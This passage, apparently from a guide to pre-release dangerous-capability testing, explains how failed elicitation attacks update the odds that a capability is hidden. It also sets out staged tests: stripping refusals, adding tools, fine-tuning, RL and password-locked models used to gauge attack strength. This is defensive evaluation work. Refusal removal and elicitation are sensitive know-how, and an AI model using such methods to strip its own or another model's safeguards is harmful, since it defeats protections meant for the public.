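p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose *p* is 30%. A failed attack reduces this probability to about 8% if the attack is strong (*d* = 80%), but only to about 26% if it is weak (*d* = 20%). The weak attack is still worth trying first because it takes little effort and a success would settle the question.

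After an attack fails, a developer will usually learn more by spending money on a different kind of attack, or on an outside team with different expertise, than by repeating the first attack. If two independent attacks, each with a *d* of 80%, both failed, the probability would fall below 2%. But if the second attack uses the same data and fails for the same reason as the first, the probability stays near 8%.

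Evaluators can't observe *d* directly, but they can get a rough idea of it by trying the attack on a password-locked model.

### A staged procedure

Since a cheap success can settle the matter and a cheap failure can't, it makes sense to run the tests roughly in order of cost. A developer could proceed as follows:

1. **Set the rules in advance.** Write down the threshold, the margin, the assumed attacker, the budget and the size of gain that would justify more work. Give them to an outside reviewer before any testing begins, so that a disappointing score can't change them.
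2. **Remove the refusals.** Check that the model's general ability has survived, then run the dangerous-capability tests.
3. **Add what users will have anyway.** Give the model a browser, suitable software, better prompts, more tokens and repeated attempts.
4. **Fine-tune briefly.** Try LoRA and full fine-tuning with a range of settings and several seeds, for up to about 1,000 steps.
5. **Use the expensive methods if the result is still in doubt.** These include longer training, reinforcement learning, new expert data and an independent team.

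After the second stage and each later one, the developer takes the highest score it has confirmed on fresh questions, adds the uncertainty and the margin, and compares the total with the threshold. If the total reaches the threshold, the developer stops testing and keeps the weights private, though it may still offer the model through its own servers with monitoring. If the total is so low that the remaining methods are very unlikely to raise it to the threshold, the developer can stop testing and release the model. Otherwise, it goes on to the next stage.

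A model that scores 15 after the third stage would probably need only a short fine-tuning run to confirm that it is far from a threshold of 60. This keeps the cost low for most small developers. A developer that runs out of money before the result is clear should not treat that as evidence of safety. It can hold the model back, give access only to selected users, or ask someone with more resources to continue the tests.

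With a margin of 4 points and an uncertainty of 3, the example works out like this:

| Steps | Score | Score + uncertainty + margin | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 52 | Continue |
| 100 | 52 | 59 | Continue |
| 1,000 | 56 | 63 | Stop and keep the weights private |

The developer does not need the 10,000-step run, which would add about nine times the training it has already done. More training could only raise the highest score it has found. If it thinks 56 is too high because of noise, it would do better to spend the money on more questions. A larger test might put the true score after 1,000 steps at 54, with an uncertainty of 1 point. The total would then be 59, and the developer would have a reason to pay for the longer run.
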